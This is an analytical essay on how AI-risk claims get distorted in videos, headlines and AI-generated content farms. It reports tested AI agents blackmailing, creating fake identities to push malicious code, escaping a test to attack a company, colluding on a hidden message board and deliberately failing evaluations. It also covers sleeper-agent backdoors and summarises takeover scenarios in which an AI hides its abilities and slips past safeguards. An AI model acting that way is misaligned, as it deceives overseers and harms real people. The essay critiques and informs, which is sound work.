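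In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. This is strong evidence that marketing departments didn't invent the fear, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are right. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, accepts that its staff believe what they say but sees no reason why anyone else should.

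The dilemma also leaves out a view that many people at these companies hold, that the technology is dangerous but less careful rivals would build it anyway. Newport regards this as an excuse, and it may be one, but people can sincerely believe it. One of his readers compared the AI companies with oil companies in the 1970s, which knew about the risks of their product and hid them. By that comparison, staying silent would have been worse than publishing a frightening report.

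The usual reply to Newport is that safety work requires companies to disclose bad results. This justifies some of their publications but not others. When a model misbehaves in a test, publishing the result helps other laboratories and lets people whose systems the model touched protect themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no product to sell, gave this reason for publishing a security incident of its own in August 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* also describes how its staff worked with the software platform GitHub to clean up what an AI agent had left there and notify the users involved.

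A forecast, unlike an experiment, reports no result that anyone could check or fix. Newport dismisses Anthropic's white papers in general as "earnest pseudoscience", but his objection is much stronger against "When AI builds itself" than against the blackmail experiment. So a video that quotes Hubinger's 10% correctly is faithful to its source, even if there is little evidence for the number.

### A 70% risk calculated by nobody

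In 2024 Digital Engine released a video in which the actor Stephen Fry described a "$100 billion plan with a 70 percent risk of killing us all". On-screen text attributed the figure, a "70% chance of extinction", to two chatbots, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Fry added that the work of Hinton and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever was "likely part of the AI's risk calculations".

The chatbots did not calculate risk in any ordinary sense. To calculate the risk of extinction, someone would have to set out how it might happen, estimate the chance of each step and give evidence for those estimates. A chatbot asked for a percentage can produce one without doing any of this, by drawing on the many guesses people have published. If some of those guesses were Hinton's, the answer partly repeats his opinion. Two chatbots also don't count as two independent experts, because their developers trained them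 on much of the same text.

The video makers also influenced the answers through their questions. In a chat record from the production, the user asks a model to restate its answer in a more "creative, conversational, entertaining, blunt, short" form. This request makes a frightening reply more likely, because short, blunt answers leave out qualifications and entertaining ones need some drama. Viewers who don't look up the request hear the reply as the AI's considered judgment.

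An update near the end of the production shows how much the wording mattered. A newer model first estimated the chance of extinction at 40% to 50%. After the makers pressed it to be honest, blunt and realistic, it put humanity's chance of *survival* at 30% to 40%, or a 60% to 70% chance of extinction. The estimate rose by about 20 percentage points even though nothing about the world had changed between the two questions. The video treats the second answer as the more honest one, but "blunt" and "realistic" are also cues that the user expects bad news.

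The video also misreports real research. It cites Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study as showing that AI deception "can be undetectable". The researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave only when they saw a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt. Standard safety training failed to remove this hidden behavior, but the study didn't show that the deception was impossible to detect.

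Anthropic had published a follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a few months before the video. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, and these probes detected with high accuracy when the model was about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that the method might not work on deception that arises by itself, because they had planted the behavior they were detecting. The video could fairly have described detection as an unsolved problem, but it cited only the first study and left viewers with a conclusion that Anthropic had already undercut.

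People who follow AI risk disagreed about the video overall. In an online discussion, one called it the best introduction for beginners they had found. Another thought it got the basics reasonably right but objected to its claim that OpenAI had broken a promise not to work with armed forces. OpenAI had dropped a ban on military use from its terms of service, which this commenter considered an ordinary policy change.

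Open Culture's *Stephen Fry Explains Why Artificial Intelligence Has a “70% Risk* (2024) then presented the percentage as a fact about AI that Fry explains. Anyone who read only that headline would not know that the figure came from a chatbot.

### An error at third hand

Retellings of retellings introduce new errors. *THE MACHINES HAVE CHOSEN DEATH*, an episode of Darren Marlar's show Weird Darkness, covers Anthropic's blackmail experiment. It cites 19 references, including the study itself and many news stories, but dates the experiment to June 2024. That is a year too early, and eleven months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the model at the center of the story.

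Another mistake, easier to trace, is that the script combines two victims into one man. Marlar introduces Kyle Johnson as "the engineer responsible" for replacing the AI, but a few sentences later the AI plans to blackmail "the executive". The engineer comes from Anthropic's May test and Johnson from the June study, and the reference list includes news stories about both.

According to the script, "the best behaving AIs" chose blackmail 79% of the time, but the next paragraph gives Meta's Llama 4 a rate of 12%. The 79% figure is the lowest in the news reports that covered only five models, while the 12% figure appears in Live Science, which is also on Marlar's list.

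Marlar says that AI tools may have helped create some of the content and that he is not an AI voice. AI assistance might explain the wrong date. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) checked 100 news articles that a detector had labeled AI-generated and 100 it had labeled human-written. It found at least one invented claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second, and wrong dates and statistics were typical. But people also misdate events, and a hurried writer could easily have merged the two tests without AI.

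### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's blackmail experiment was set in a fictional company, so a video maker who wanted a real victim had to imply that there was one. In the summer of 2026, AI agents did act against real people and companies.

On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. AISI had been testing seven models on simulated computer networks, in which each agent had to find a piece of protected data. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and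 AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's report contains details that complicate a simpler story. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it did not escape. They had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and nobody had told the agent to stay away from real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. That explains only part of the behavior, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went outside the test.

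Accurate numbers from the same tests can also give quite different impressions. AISI reports unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives nine of 43 runs, or 21%, because it counts only Mythos 5. The other run with unsanctioned actions was one of 35 that tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or 3%. A video maker could accurately quote any of these rates, but none of them is a rate for ordinary use, where the filters are on.

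In October, AISI published a second investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. This weakens the common defense that models misbehave in stress tests because they know the scenario is fake. In July a model acted against real people, so a model's belief that everything is simulated doesn't guarantee safety. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behavior seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

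Tech Times' *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reported these findings under a headline that adds "Even When Tests Flagged the Risk to Real People". The attack on a real project happened in July, and the questions about harm to real people came up in later simulations. The headline makes them sound like one event, in which a model ignored warnings in the middle of an attack. "No mercy" also implies cruelty, which AISI didn't report. AISI's explanation was that the agent kept looking for ways to finish its task. The subheading, about malicious code and fake identities, is accurate. Scientific American described the July incident dramatically without such additions, and told readers that the maintainer had rejected the code.

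In the second, larger incident, OpenAI's agents were being tested on their hacking ability when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely discussed essay about it, which he also narrates on YouTube. He opens by describing "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI, the last of which ended up "taking over part of OpenAI itself".

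METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses plainer language. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. They describe agents that used a shared, unsanctioned "message board" to coordinate a multi-day hack. mitú's *Did AI Agents Really Form a ‘Civilization’?* adds that more than a thousand agents used the board, and that some volunteered to fail their own evaluations so that others could learn to avoid getting caught. Weeks later, another wave of agents found the board and gained full administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

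Each of Patel's phrases refers to a real event. "Civilization" is his metaphor for agents that divided up work and left records for their successors. The metaphor isn't absurd, but it suggests a lasting society, which a message board doesn't establish. "Taking over part of OpenAI" is more misleading. Administrator access is alarming because it lets an intruder read, change or delete a great deal, but it isn't control over part of the company. Patel does tell his audience that METR investigated only the attack on Hugging Face, so his most dramatic claim concerns an episode that METR's team hadn't examined.

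Another YouTube video about the same incident is titled "This Is the AI Nightmare Everyone Warned About — and It Just Happened". The machine-written summary in Summify's *This Is the AI Nightmare Everyone Warned About* calls the breakout a sign of AI's "capability for self-preservation", although it attributes the breakout in the same sentence to the model trying to cheat on a benchmark, not to survive. The phrase may be the summarizer's own, and the software also spells the model's name "Saul", so it would be unfair to blame the video maker for either.

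The early accounts of the OpenAI incident instead understated its scale. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, based on the company's first disclosure, described a single agent. PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) later reported hundreds, and Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* reported thousands. The numbers may differ partly because of what each outlet counted, since an agent that read the message board didn't necessarily attack anyone. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complain that the August investigation showed the incident was "much worse" than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. They campaign against building such systems at all, but the later reports support them on this point. A video maker who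 relied on the first announcement would have understated the danger.

Some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a publicity stunt, according to the legal news service Out-Law. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's report, in which the government body admits that it had no live monitoring and was too slow to reconsider open internet access. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, accepted on PBS that the breakout had happened but called the story of machines gone rogue a distraction from the real problem.

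### Types of distortion

The errors in these cases fall into eight types, and people introduced them at every stage, from the paper's abstract to the video.

| Distortion | Example | Who introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost conditions | A result for one model becomes a result for "AI" | Researchers, in their abstracts |
| Overstated cause | A correlation between wine and cancer becomes "wine causes cancer" | Press officers and journalists |
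| False measurement | Chatbots' replies to leading prompts become a 70% risk of extinction | Makers of the Fry video |
| Missing follow-up | Deception is "undetectable", although probes had detected it | Makers of the Fry video |
| Merged events | The engineer in one test and the executive in another become one man | Weird Darkness |
| Invented motive | An agent that persists with its task shows "no mercy" | Tech Times, in its headline |
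| Inflated metaphor | Administrator access becomes "taking over part of OpenAI" | Patel |
| Understatement | An attack by a large group of agents becomes the work of one | Early accounts of OpenAI's disclosure |

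## Takeover scenarios told as stories

Viewers can check a video about a stress test or a hacking incident against the record of what happened. A takeover scenario describes events that haven't happened, so viewers can check a video about one only against the written story it follows and how confident the writers said they were.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Spartz decided to shift from covering developments in the AI industry to narrative, including videos about different ways superhuman AI could take over. He said that "telling stories" about AI disaster evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". He may well be right, though a story can evoke that emotion without being accurate.

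### A takeover seen by a bystander

Spartz released "POV: What You Would See During an AI Takeover" on October 19, 2025, and it passed two million views within weeks. The video adapts the story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

The story concerns an AI called Sable and Galvanic, the company that trains it. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the main passages with page numbers. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to work on a large collection of math problems. Sable reasons in long strings of numbers instead of English, and a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts. Galvanic has trained it not to escape, but its thoughts drift into a form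 that the safeguards don't recognize. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, still unproven when the book came out, but holds back to avoid attention. Later it tampers with the smaller model that Galvanic makes from it and builds a specialist in biomedicine, and a global pandemic follows.

*If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) calls Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario fictional. The two consider the route nearly impossible to predict and are confident only about the ending, so they don't claim that events will go this way.

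Spartz's title is fairly faithful to this. The word "would" makes the scene conditional, describing what a bystander might notice if a takeover happened. Spartz also links to detailed sources and recommends "the full book" to viewers who want more. When the Lifeboat Foundation's *POV* reposted the video, it kept the "if" but added that the takeover might occur in the "VERY near future".

### *AI 2027* and the word "realistic"

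The other story that video makers have retold most is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's text in a livelier style. The story is about a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI agents do more and more of its research. The agents become superhuman programmers in March 2027, and by December they far surpass the best humans at every mental task.

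AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain stops using a model that is working against it, and people keep control, although a very small group holds most of the power. In the other, OpenBrain keeps using the model, and in mid-2030 an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The authors call the story their "best guess" and "one of many possible futures". They consider the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and think the decisive leap in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. For the part where the AI is planning against its makers, they compare their task to predicting the chess moves of a much stronger player.

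In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their modal year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later. The modal year is the single most likely one, but it can still be unlikely. If, to use invented numbers, 2027 had a 15% chance and every other year had less, 2027 would be the mode, but there would be an 85% chance that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year. The median is the year by which the chance that it has arrived reaches 50%.

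Spartz's version of this story, "AI 2027: A Realistic Scenario of AI Takeover", runs for almost 38 minutes, according to a list of videos by Species | Documenting AGI. He used the word "realistic" again in the title of a May 2026 video, "The First 48 Hours of an AI Civil War - A Realistic Scenario".

"Realistic" can mean either full of lifelike detail or likely to happen. *AI 2027* is realistic in the first sense, with details such as committee votes and leaked memos. The authors never said that their story would probably come true, but a viewer could easily take the title to mean that it would.

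Spartz named one video "How AI Takeover Could Happen In 2 Years: A Scenario", after a story by Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research. In Species | Documenting AGI's *Yes, AI Will Take Your Job. But What Happens NEXT Is Worse*, he tells viewers near the start that they are watching a scenario. The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon* also presents Clymer's story, with an AI narrator and an introduction by an AI clone of the host's voice.

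### Two other retellings

The best-known video about *AI 2027* is *We're not ready for superintelligence*, which Aric Floyd presents and 80,000 Hours released in July 2025. According to the transcript in Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, Floyd says in his introduction that the report "predicts the extinction of the human race unless we make different choices". He includes the important "unless" condition, covers both endings, and correctly describes the deadly one as the authors' best guess about what would follow.

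Floyd is less careful about their record. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in 2021, and Floyd lists what it got right, such as export controls on chips and training runs costing $100 million. He calls Kokotajlo "very early and very right". *AI 2027* lists much the same successes but adds that the earlier scenario "got many things wrong". Floyd leaves that out, along with the paper's warning that the leap in 2027 could be five times slower or faster.

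Floyd says the scenario is "not prophecy" and that events are "very unlikely" to go exactly as it depicts. He then plays clips of several critics, one of whom expects all of this to take at least a decade and probably much longer. But these remarks come after both endings, and since the average view covered only 29% of the video, most viewers probably never heard them.

BBC World Service's *AI2027* is only eight minutes long. Its narrator says near the beginning that the paper's authors "predict" that humanity "will be wiped out", and doesn't mention the less deadly ending until late in the video. The narrator also puts the killing in the "mid-2030s", whereas *AI 2027* puts it in mid-2030. This mistake makes the danger seem less immediate, so not every error in these videos is sensational. Most of the script uses "the scenario says" or "the researchers imagine", and a critic in the video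 calls the events "extremely unlikely to happen soon".

### Illustration, forecast and argument

People who disagree about these videos often expect different things from a story. A story meant as an illustration only has to show that an outcome is possible, so one coherent route is enough, however unlikely. A forecast needs a probability and a date so that people can later check how accurate it was. An argument gives reasons for thinking an outcome likely, and those reasons should still hold if the plot changes.

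Sable is an illustration in a book that makes its argument in other chapters. *AI 2027* is closer to a forecast. It states that its goal is predictive accuracy, and it offers prizes for the best rival scenarios so that people can judge years later who was right. It gives dates and ranges for particular steps, but no probability for the whole story.

Rational Animations worked with ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, on a video that makes its argument without a plot. The script, published in *RA x ControlAI video*, describes, stage by stage, what could happen if AIs keep getting smarter. It tells viewers that people "do have to actually avoid" extinction, not that extinction is unavoidable.

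A story becomes a problem when a viewer treats it as evidence rather than illustration. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation* argues that people can adapt the same narrative to support opposite conclusions, so a narrative can help someone understand evidence but can't replace it. It also criticizes the forecasting models behind *AI 2027*, comparing them to city budgets in which a skilled Excel user can justify any project.

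Another critic, quoted in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* (2025), complained that the authors had obscured their research with "very specific narrative". The criticism is a little unfair to the written version, which links to separate papers on timelines, the speed of progress and the goals of future AIs. It fits the videos better, since they are mostly plot.

### Eight steps at 80%

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. The deadly ending of *AI 2027* depends on roughly these steps:

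1. An AI company automates most of its programming.
2. Its AI agents speed up research until they surpass the best human researchers.
3. Training gives the agents goals that the company didn't intend.
4. The safety team finds warning signs but no proof.
5. The committee in charge votes to keep using the model.
6. The model builds a successor that serves the model's goals, and the government comes to depend on it.
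7. The American and Chinese AIs secretly cooperate and hand over to a joint system.
8. The joint system kills almost everyone.

If each of the eight steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is about 17%. The 80% figure is invented, and some steps surely deserve a lower one. Someone who finds every scene quite believable may think the whole story is too, even though by their own estimates it probably won't happen. For the story to have a 50% chance, each step would need a chance of about 92%.

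In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this mistake even among professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events can't be more likely together than either is alone. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

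Attempts to show that a story is realistic by documenting its parts have the same problem. AI in Context published a list of references, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, for its own 2026 video about Sable. The section "How Realistic Is the Sable Story?" links to research on models that resist shutdown, notice that they are being tested or scheme against their developers. This research is a good reason to take the individual steps seriously, but it doesn't show how likely they are to happen together.

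### Many routes to the same end

The usual reply is that the argument doesn't depend on this particular story, because if one route fails, another may lead to the same outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to an ice cube in hot water, which we know will melt even though we can't predict where each molecule will go. Similarly, a beginner at chess can predict that a grandmaster will beat them without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves.

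The mathematics can support this reply. If ten independent routes to a takeover each had a 17% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 84%.

But the routes in these stories are not independent. Nearly all of them require someone to build AI that far surpasses people, training to give it the wrong goals, and its makers to miss the problem or carry on anyway. If every route shares the first four steps in the list above, again at 80% each, the chance that all four happen is about 41%, and adding more endings can't raise the total above that. If training works well, none of these routes leads to a takeover. There may also be many ways to prevent a takeover, and a list of disasters leaves those out.

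In its version of Sable, AI in Context removed the AI's long-term memory and its private numerical language, and ran it as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind. The story still ends in extinction, and the makers conclude that more capable versions of existing technology "might be sufficient" for a risky situation. The second version is useful because it shows which assumptions the plot can do without. It doesn't show that extinction is likely, since the writers chose the ending.

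Floyd gives a short version of the many-routes reply in his 2025 video, telling viewers that "we can't say exactly how we will get there" but "that's where we're headed". He is talking about human-level AI, and he has some support, because most of the critics whose clips he plays dispute when it will arrive more than whether it will. Making the same claim about extinction would require a separate argument.

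### Too little argument or too little detail

In its own review of the project, 80,000 Hours reported that the writer Matt Reardon's main criticism of its *AI 2027* video was that it didn't make an argument. That is a little too strong, because Floyd stops the story to explain that companies train AIs by rewarding behavior, so a model may learn only to look good on tests, and he mentions real models that cheated. But he relies on the plot, not argument, for the claims that a government would hand power to such a system and that it would then kill people.

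The makers chose a story because they thought a new channel needed something people would watch before they trusted the channel. They believe the form helped, because a story makes people want to know what happens next. Some commenters still found the video "too speculative" or called it fear-mongering.

By March 2026, 80,000 Hours had come to a view close to Reardon's. It wrote that its first two videos had been "circling around" the central message, and that it wanted to go through "at least one whole argument" for the risk of losing control of AI. Its third video therefore combines the Sable story with the book's reasoning and includes people who disagree with the book. One commenter liked the video but couldn't tell how Sable's virus stopped its competitors, or why Sable did what it did in the final part.

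In autumn 2026 the comedian Josh Johnson made the opposite complaint, that people who warn of extinction never say how it would happen. Some of them do. *AI 2027* gives the month the company gets its first superhuman programmer and the kind of weapon that kills people three years later. But many public warnings give little more than a percentage, and someone who has heard only those has good reason to ask for more detail.

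A storyteller will find it hard to satisfy both Johnson and the commenters who found the video too speculative. "AI will kill everyone somehow" is always at least as likely as any particular account of how, because it is true if any of the accounts is true. But it gives a listener nothing to picture and very little to check. Each detail a storyteller adds to answer Johnson's question makes the story easier to follow but less likely to come true.

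## AI-narrated content farms and YouTube's rules against them

Unlike the takeover videos, a content farm's video may have no source or cite one that doesn't exist. Its makers need only a topic that people already click on and software that makes videos cheap enough to produce by the hundred.

### How a farm makes a video

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, describes how content farm operators find a popular kind of video, such as courtroom or police bodycam footage, and fill the niche with AI-generated copies. They can also change subjects quickly. Tangermann reports in *Someone Used AI to Make a Fake Avi Loeb on YouTube* that one channel had been posting health advice in Tagalog from a "Dr. Ricardo Reyes" before it started to impersonate the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb on November 24, 2025. Loeb was in the news at the time for suggesting that an object passing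 through the solar system might be an alien spacecraft.

Next, someone asks a language model for a script. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *Deceitful AI Videos Mislead Seniors on Important Health Issues* describes people with no medical training prompting ChatGPT or Gemini, which write the script and invent studies to support it. This is a reconstruction from finished videos, their metadata and one email, so the details may differ from farm to farm.

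Scripts usually follow a formula that a model can fill with new details every day. *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) describes the formula behind a wave of invented news about Democratic-run US states. The videos claim that big companies are fleeing California, shops are running out of food, and teachers are quitting in large numbers. CNN debunked one channel's claim that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California.

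The makers then add synthetic narration. The narrator on Senior Secrets, a health channel with 321,000 subscribers, sounds like a youngish, slightly monotonous North American man who occasionally stresses the wrong word. The makers pair the voice with stock footage and simple cartoons. Other farms use AI to generate the visuals too. In the fake Loeb videos, the astronomer moves jerkily in front of a stopped clock.

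The thumbnails and titles also follow a pattern. Senior Secrets puts red and yellow banners resembling crime-scene tape on its thumbnails and often opens its titles with "Over 60?".

Then the makers upload the video and start the next one. A similar channel, Senior Power Daily, released 304 videos in its first few months, more than two a day. Pete Kelly, who runs the history channel History Time, told 404 Media that a competitor can now do in a day what used to take six months.

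A content farm can profit even if most of its videos fail. In a hypothetical case, a farm spends $5 on each of 100 videos and earns $4 per 1,000 views. If 99 of the videos get 500 views each and one gets 200,000, the farm spends $500 and earns about $1,000. Without the hit, it would earn about $200 and lose money. Its operators don't need to predict which video will succeed. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach to opening a lock by trying every combination.

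The study also describes AI agents that can research trends, draft and schedule posts, and cut long videos into short ones, all from a single prompt. In TikTok searches run for the study in June 2025, accounts that specialize in automated production had posted over 80% of the results with AI-generated pictures. The study didn't cover YouTube and largely left out synthetic voices, so it doesn't show how many narrated farms work this way.

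Many operators run several channels at once, as the network that covered the war in Ukraine did, so losing one channel doesn't end the business.

### What investigators counted

Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, made the broadest count. It checked the 100 most popular channels in each country, about 15,000 in total, for those that posted only AI-generated videos, as Dömös reports in *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (2026). The other investigators each followed one subject and collected the channels they came across.

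| Investigator | Subject of the videos | Channels | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapwing, reported by Dömös | Any | 278 | 63 billion |
| Indicator | Courts, crime and police | 24 | 1.7 billion |
| McGill Office for Science and Society | Health advice for older people | "Dozens" | 17 million on one channel |
| 404 Media | History to fall asleep to | Six named | 2.3 million for one video |
| Stan | Collapse of Democratic-run states | No count | Hundreds of thousands for some videos |
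| Tangermann | Cloned astronomer | 1 | 1.4 million |

Only Kapwing's figure can be expressed as a share of the channels examined, and its 278 channels are just under 2% of them. Kapwing counted a farm only if it had reached its country's top 100 and used AI for everything, so the count would miss small farms and channels that put a synthetic voice over real footage. Kapwing estimates that the 278 channels earn about $117 million a year, an average of roughly $420,000 each. This is an outsider's estimate, and a few very large channels may account for much of the total.

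Kapwing also found that AI slop made up more than 20% of what YouTube showed to new viewers. YouTube's recommendations depend partly on viewing history, which new viewers don't have, so someone who has used YouTube for years could see much more slop or hardly any.

Indicator counted 1.7 billion views on channels that exclusively or primarily post AI-generated courtroom, legal or bodycam videos. It left out the 800 million views of Courtroom Consequences, which had only recently turned to this material. Including them would have raised the total by almost half, mostly with views of older videos of another kind. View counts also don't show how many people watched or whether they were paying attention. For example, 404 Media's reporter was asleep when YouTube autoplayed the Sleepless Historian video, and woke up only when the narrator's voice broke. The next night, the reporter's homepage was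 full of similar channels.

The McGill investigation is small, but unlike the larger counts, it checked whether the videos were true. It covered the most popular videos from four health channels and found that five of the 65 scientific references they listed were real. The fakes often paired an invented paper with a real journal and the right volume and issue number. One video with 3.3 million views told older people to replace walking with five exercises, citing a Copenhagen study that doesn't exist.

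A dozen channels were also run through a tool that extracts the data attached to each upload, to find out where the videos came from. Most videos had no location. A few had a location written in Vietnamese, such as "Hoa Ky" (United States) on an English-language channel and "Pháp" (France) on several French ones. One channel answered an English interview request in Vietnamese.

Map coordinates were less useful. Many supposedly American videos led to an abandoned mining camp in the middle of Colorado, because the tool guesses coordinates from an internet address, which an uploader can easily disguise. The author concludes that many of the farms are probably in Vietnam. The place names are good evidence that Vietnamese speakers uploaded some of the videos, but not of where those people live or who employs them. One French-language video pointed to Lahore, Pakistan.

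### What people mean by AI slop

Kapwing could count channels that post only AI-generated videos because that test is fairly clear. It is harder to judge whether a video is slop. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) collected 516 posts and comments that used "AI slop" on six Reddit forums between January 2023 and October 2025, and sorted them by complaint.

Many complaints were about obvious defects, such as human bodies on cats, faces that had melted together, and a sign that read "expror" instead of "exit". Others were about cruelty, especially toward animals, plots that jump without explanation, or falsehoods such as invented celebrity deaths. Users also blamed the platforms for spreading such material. But some enjoyed it, and some defended good AI-generated work as distinct from slop. Li and Banks therefore define slop as AI-generated content that has basic defects,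 spreads with the help of platforms, and divides its audience.

The study's sample favors people who notice AI content and feel strongly enough to write about it. Two of the forums exist largely to share AI's failures, and the study concentrated on visual platforms. Still, the complaints suggest that viewers will miss farms whose videos have no visible errors, such as melted faces or misspelled signs. If a steady voice reads a false script over licensed footage of a server room, a viewer would have to know something about the subject to find anything wrong.

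### Farms that cover AI danger

None of these investigators counted channels about AI danger, so the size of that niche is unknown. Findings about other niches are only a partial guide.

AI-narrated content farms that make videos about AI doom probably exist. Farms copy subjects that already attract viewers, and Spartz's ten million views show that AI danger attracts them. The laboratories' published tests supply free material. Farms could also reuse the formula behind the fake news about California with very little rewriting, replacing teachers who quit in droves with AI researchers. The story would be more convincing because a few researchers really have resigned in protest.

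A sample of 24 legal channels can't show how many farms cover AI or how many people watch them. Courtroom videos may attract a much larger audience, or may just be the subject Indicator chose to investigate. We also can't assume that farms covering AI are as inaccurate as the health channels, where five of 65 references were real. A farm that rewrites news stories about real experiments would mostly repeat existing distortions, such as leaving out an experiment's conditions or merging separate events, while one that asks a chatbot for a new incident every morning would publish fiction.

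There are also no cloned AI scientists in these investigations. The nearest case is the fake Loeb. The real Loeb says the interstellar object could be artificial but may well be natural, while the clone's videos had titles such as "3I/ATLAS Is a PROBE — New Data Leaves No Doubt". The videos used his authority but left out his uncertainty. Someone could do the same to Geoffrey Hinton, who has given many recorded talks and attaches probabilities to his warnings.

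Loeb received hundreds of emails from fans who had noticed the channel. Viewers who were fooled had no reason to write, so the emails don't show how many people recognized it as fake. Indicator found two other channels that showed a synthetic Jack Smith, the former special counsel who prosecuted Donald Trump, sitting at a desk and reciting scripts for 10 to 15 minutes. Those videos drew more than a million views.

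Tangermann estimates that the Loeb channel could have earned $14,000 to $42,000, assuming one to three cents per view. That looks high, because at the $4 to $7 per 1,000 views that Spartz gave for his own videos, 1.4 million views would earn $5,600 to $9,800, which would still be a good return on a few weeks of generated video. Both estimates assume that YouTube had admitted the channel to its Partner Program.

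### The rules since July 2025

A content farm that breaks YouTube's monetization rules stays online but loses its income. YouTube can also remove channels that violate its Community Guidelines, which cover offenses such as spam and impersonation.

On July 15, 2025, YouTube renamed its monetization rule on "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and specified that it covers mass-produced videos. YouTube called this a minor update because such videos had never qualified for payment. According to PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies inauthentic content policy changes*, creators were confused about whether they could still earn money from videos made with AI tools, so YouTube clarified the same day that they could, provided the result wasn't mass-produced spam.

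The rule requires that an average viewer can clearly tell that a channel's videos differ from one another. A shared intro is fine if most of each video is new. A channel fails if it only reads out text from websites or news feeds, or if it makes AI-generated videos from a generic template without adding its own insight. Reviewers can't watch everything, so they may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and its titles and thumbnails. Videos that break the rule can cost the entire channel its income.

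It isn't clear that the 2025 wording changed much. None of the people 404 Media interviewed about the history channels had noticed any difference.

The company then started removing large channels, terminating 16 in January 2026 that had a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). Those views equal about 7% of the total that Kapwing attributed to its 278 channels. Li and Banks note that YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had made "managing AI slop" a priority for the year.

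In July 2026 YouTube divided the monetization rule into three categories. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) quotes the company's descriptions at length:

- Generic or repetitive content looks as if it comes from a template, or feels repetitive after several videos in a row. Image slideshows are one example, and stories in which the same thing keeps happening to the same characters are another.
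- "Unsatisfying or off-putting" content relies heavily on emotionally manipulative formulas, or seems designed to shock people only to get views. YouTube's examples include endless animals in distress, and realistic pictures that trick viewers into believing in a celebrity's death or a natural disaster.
- AI personas on sensitive topics are synthetic characters that pose as human experts and give advice on subjects such as health, law, money or politics.

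A YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that "this is not a new policy". TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) dates the changes to July 16 and describes them as a tightening. Both descriptions can be right, since adding examples to a vague rule makes it easier to enforce. A channel can lose its income under the second category whether or not it uses AI. Matt Halprin, who runs trust and safety at YouTube, said AI can help people make many good videos, and that the company objects only when they use it for "kind of content farming".

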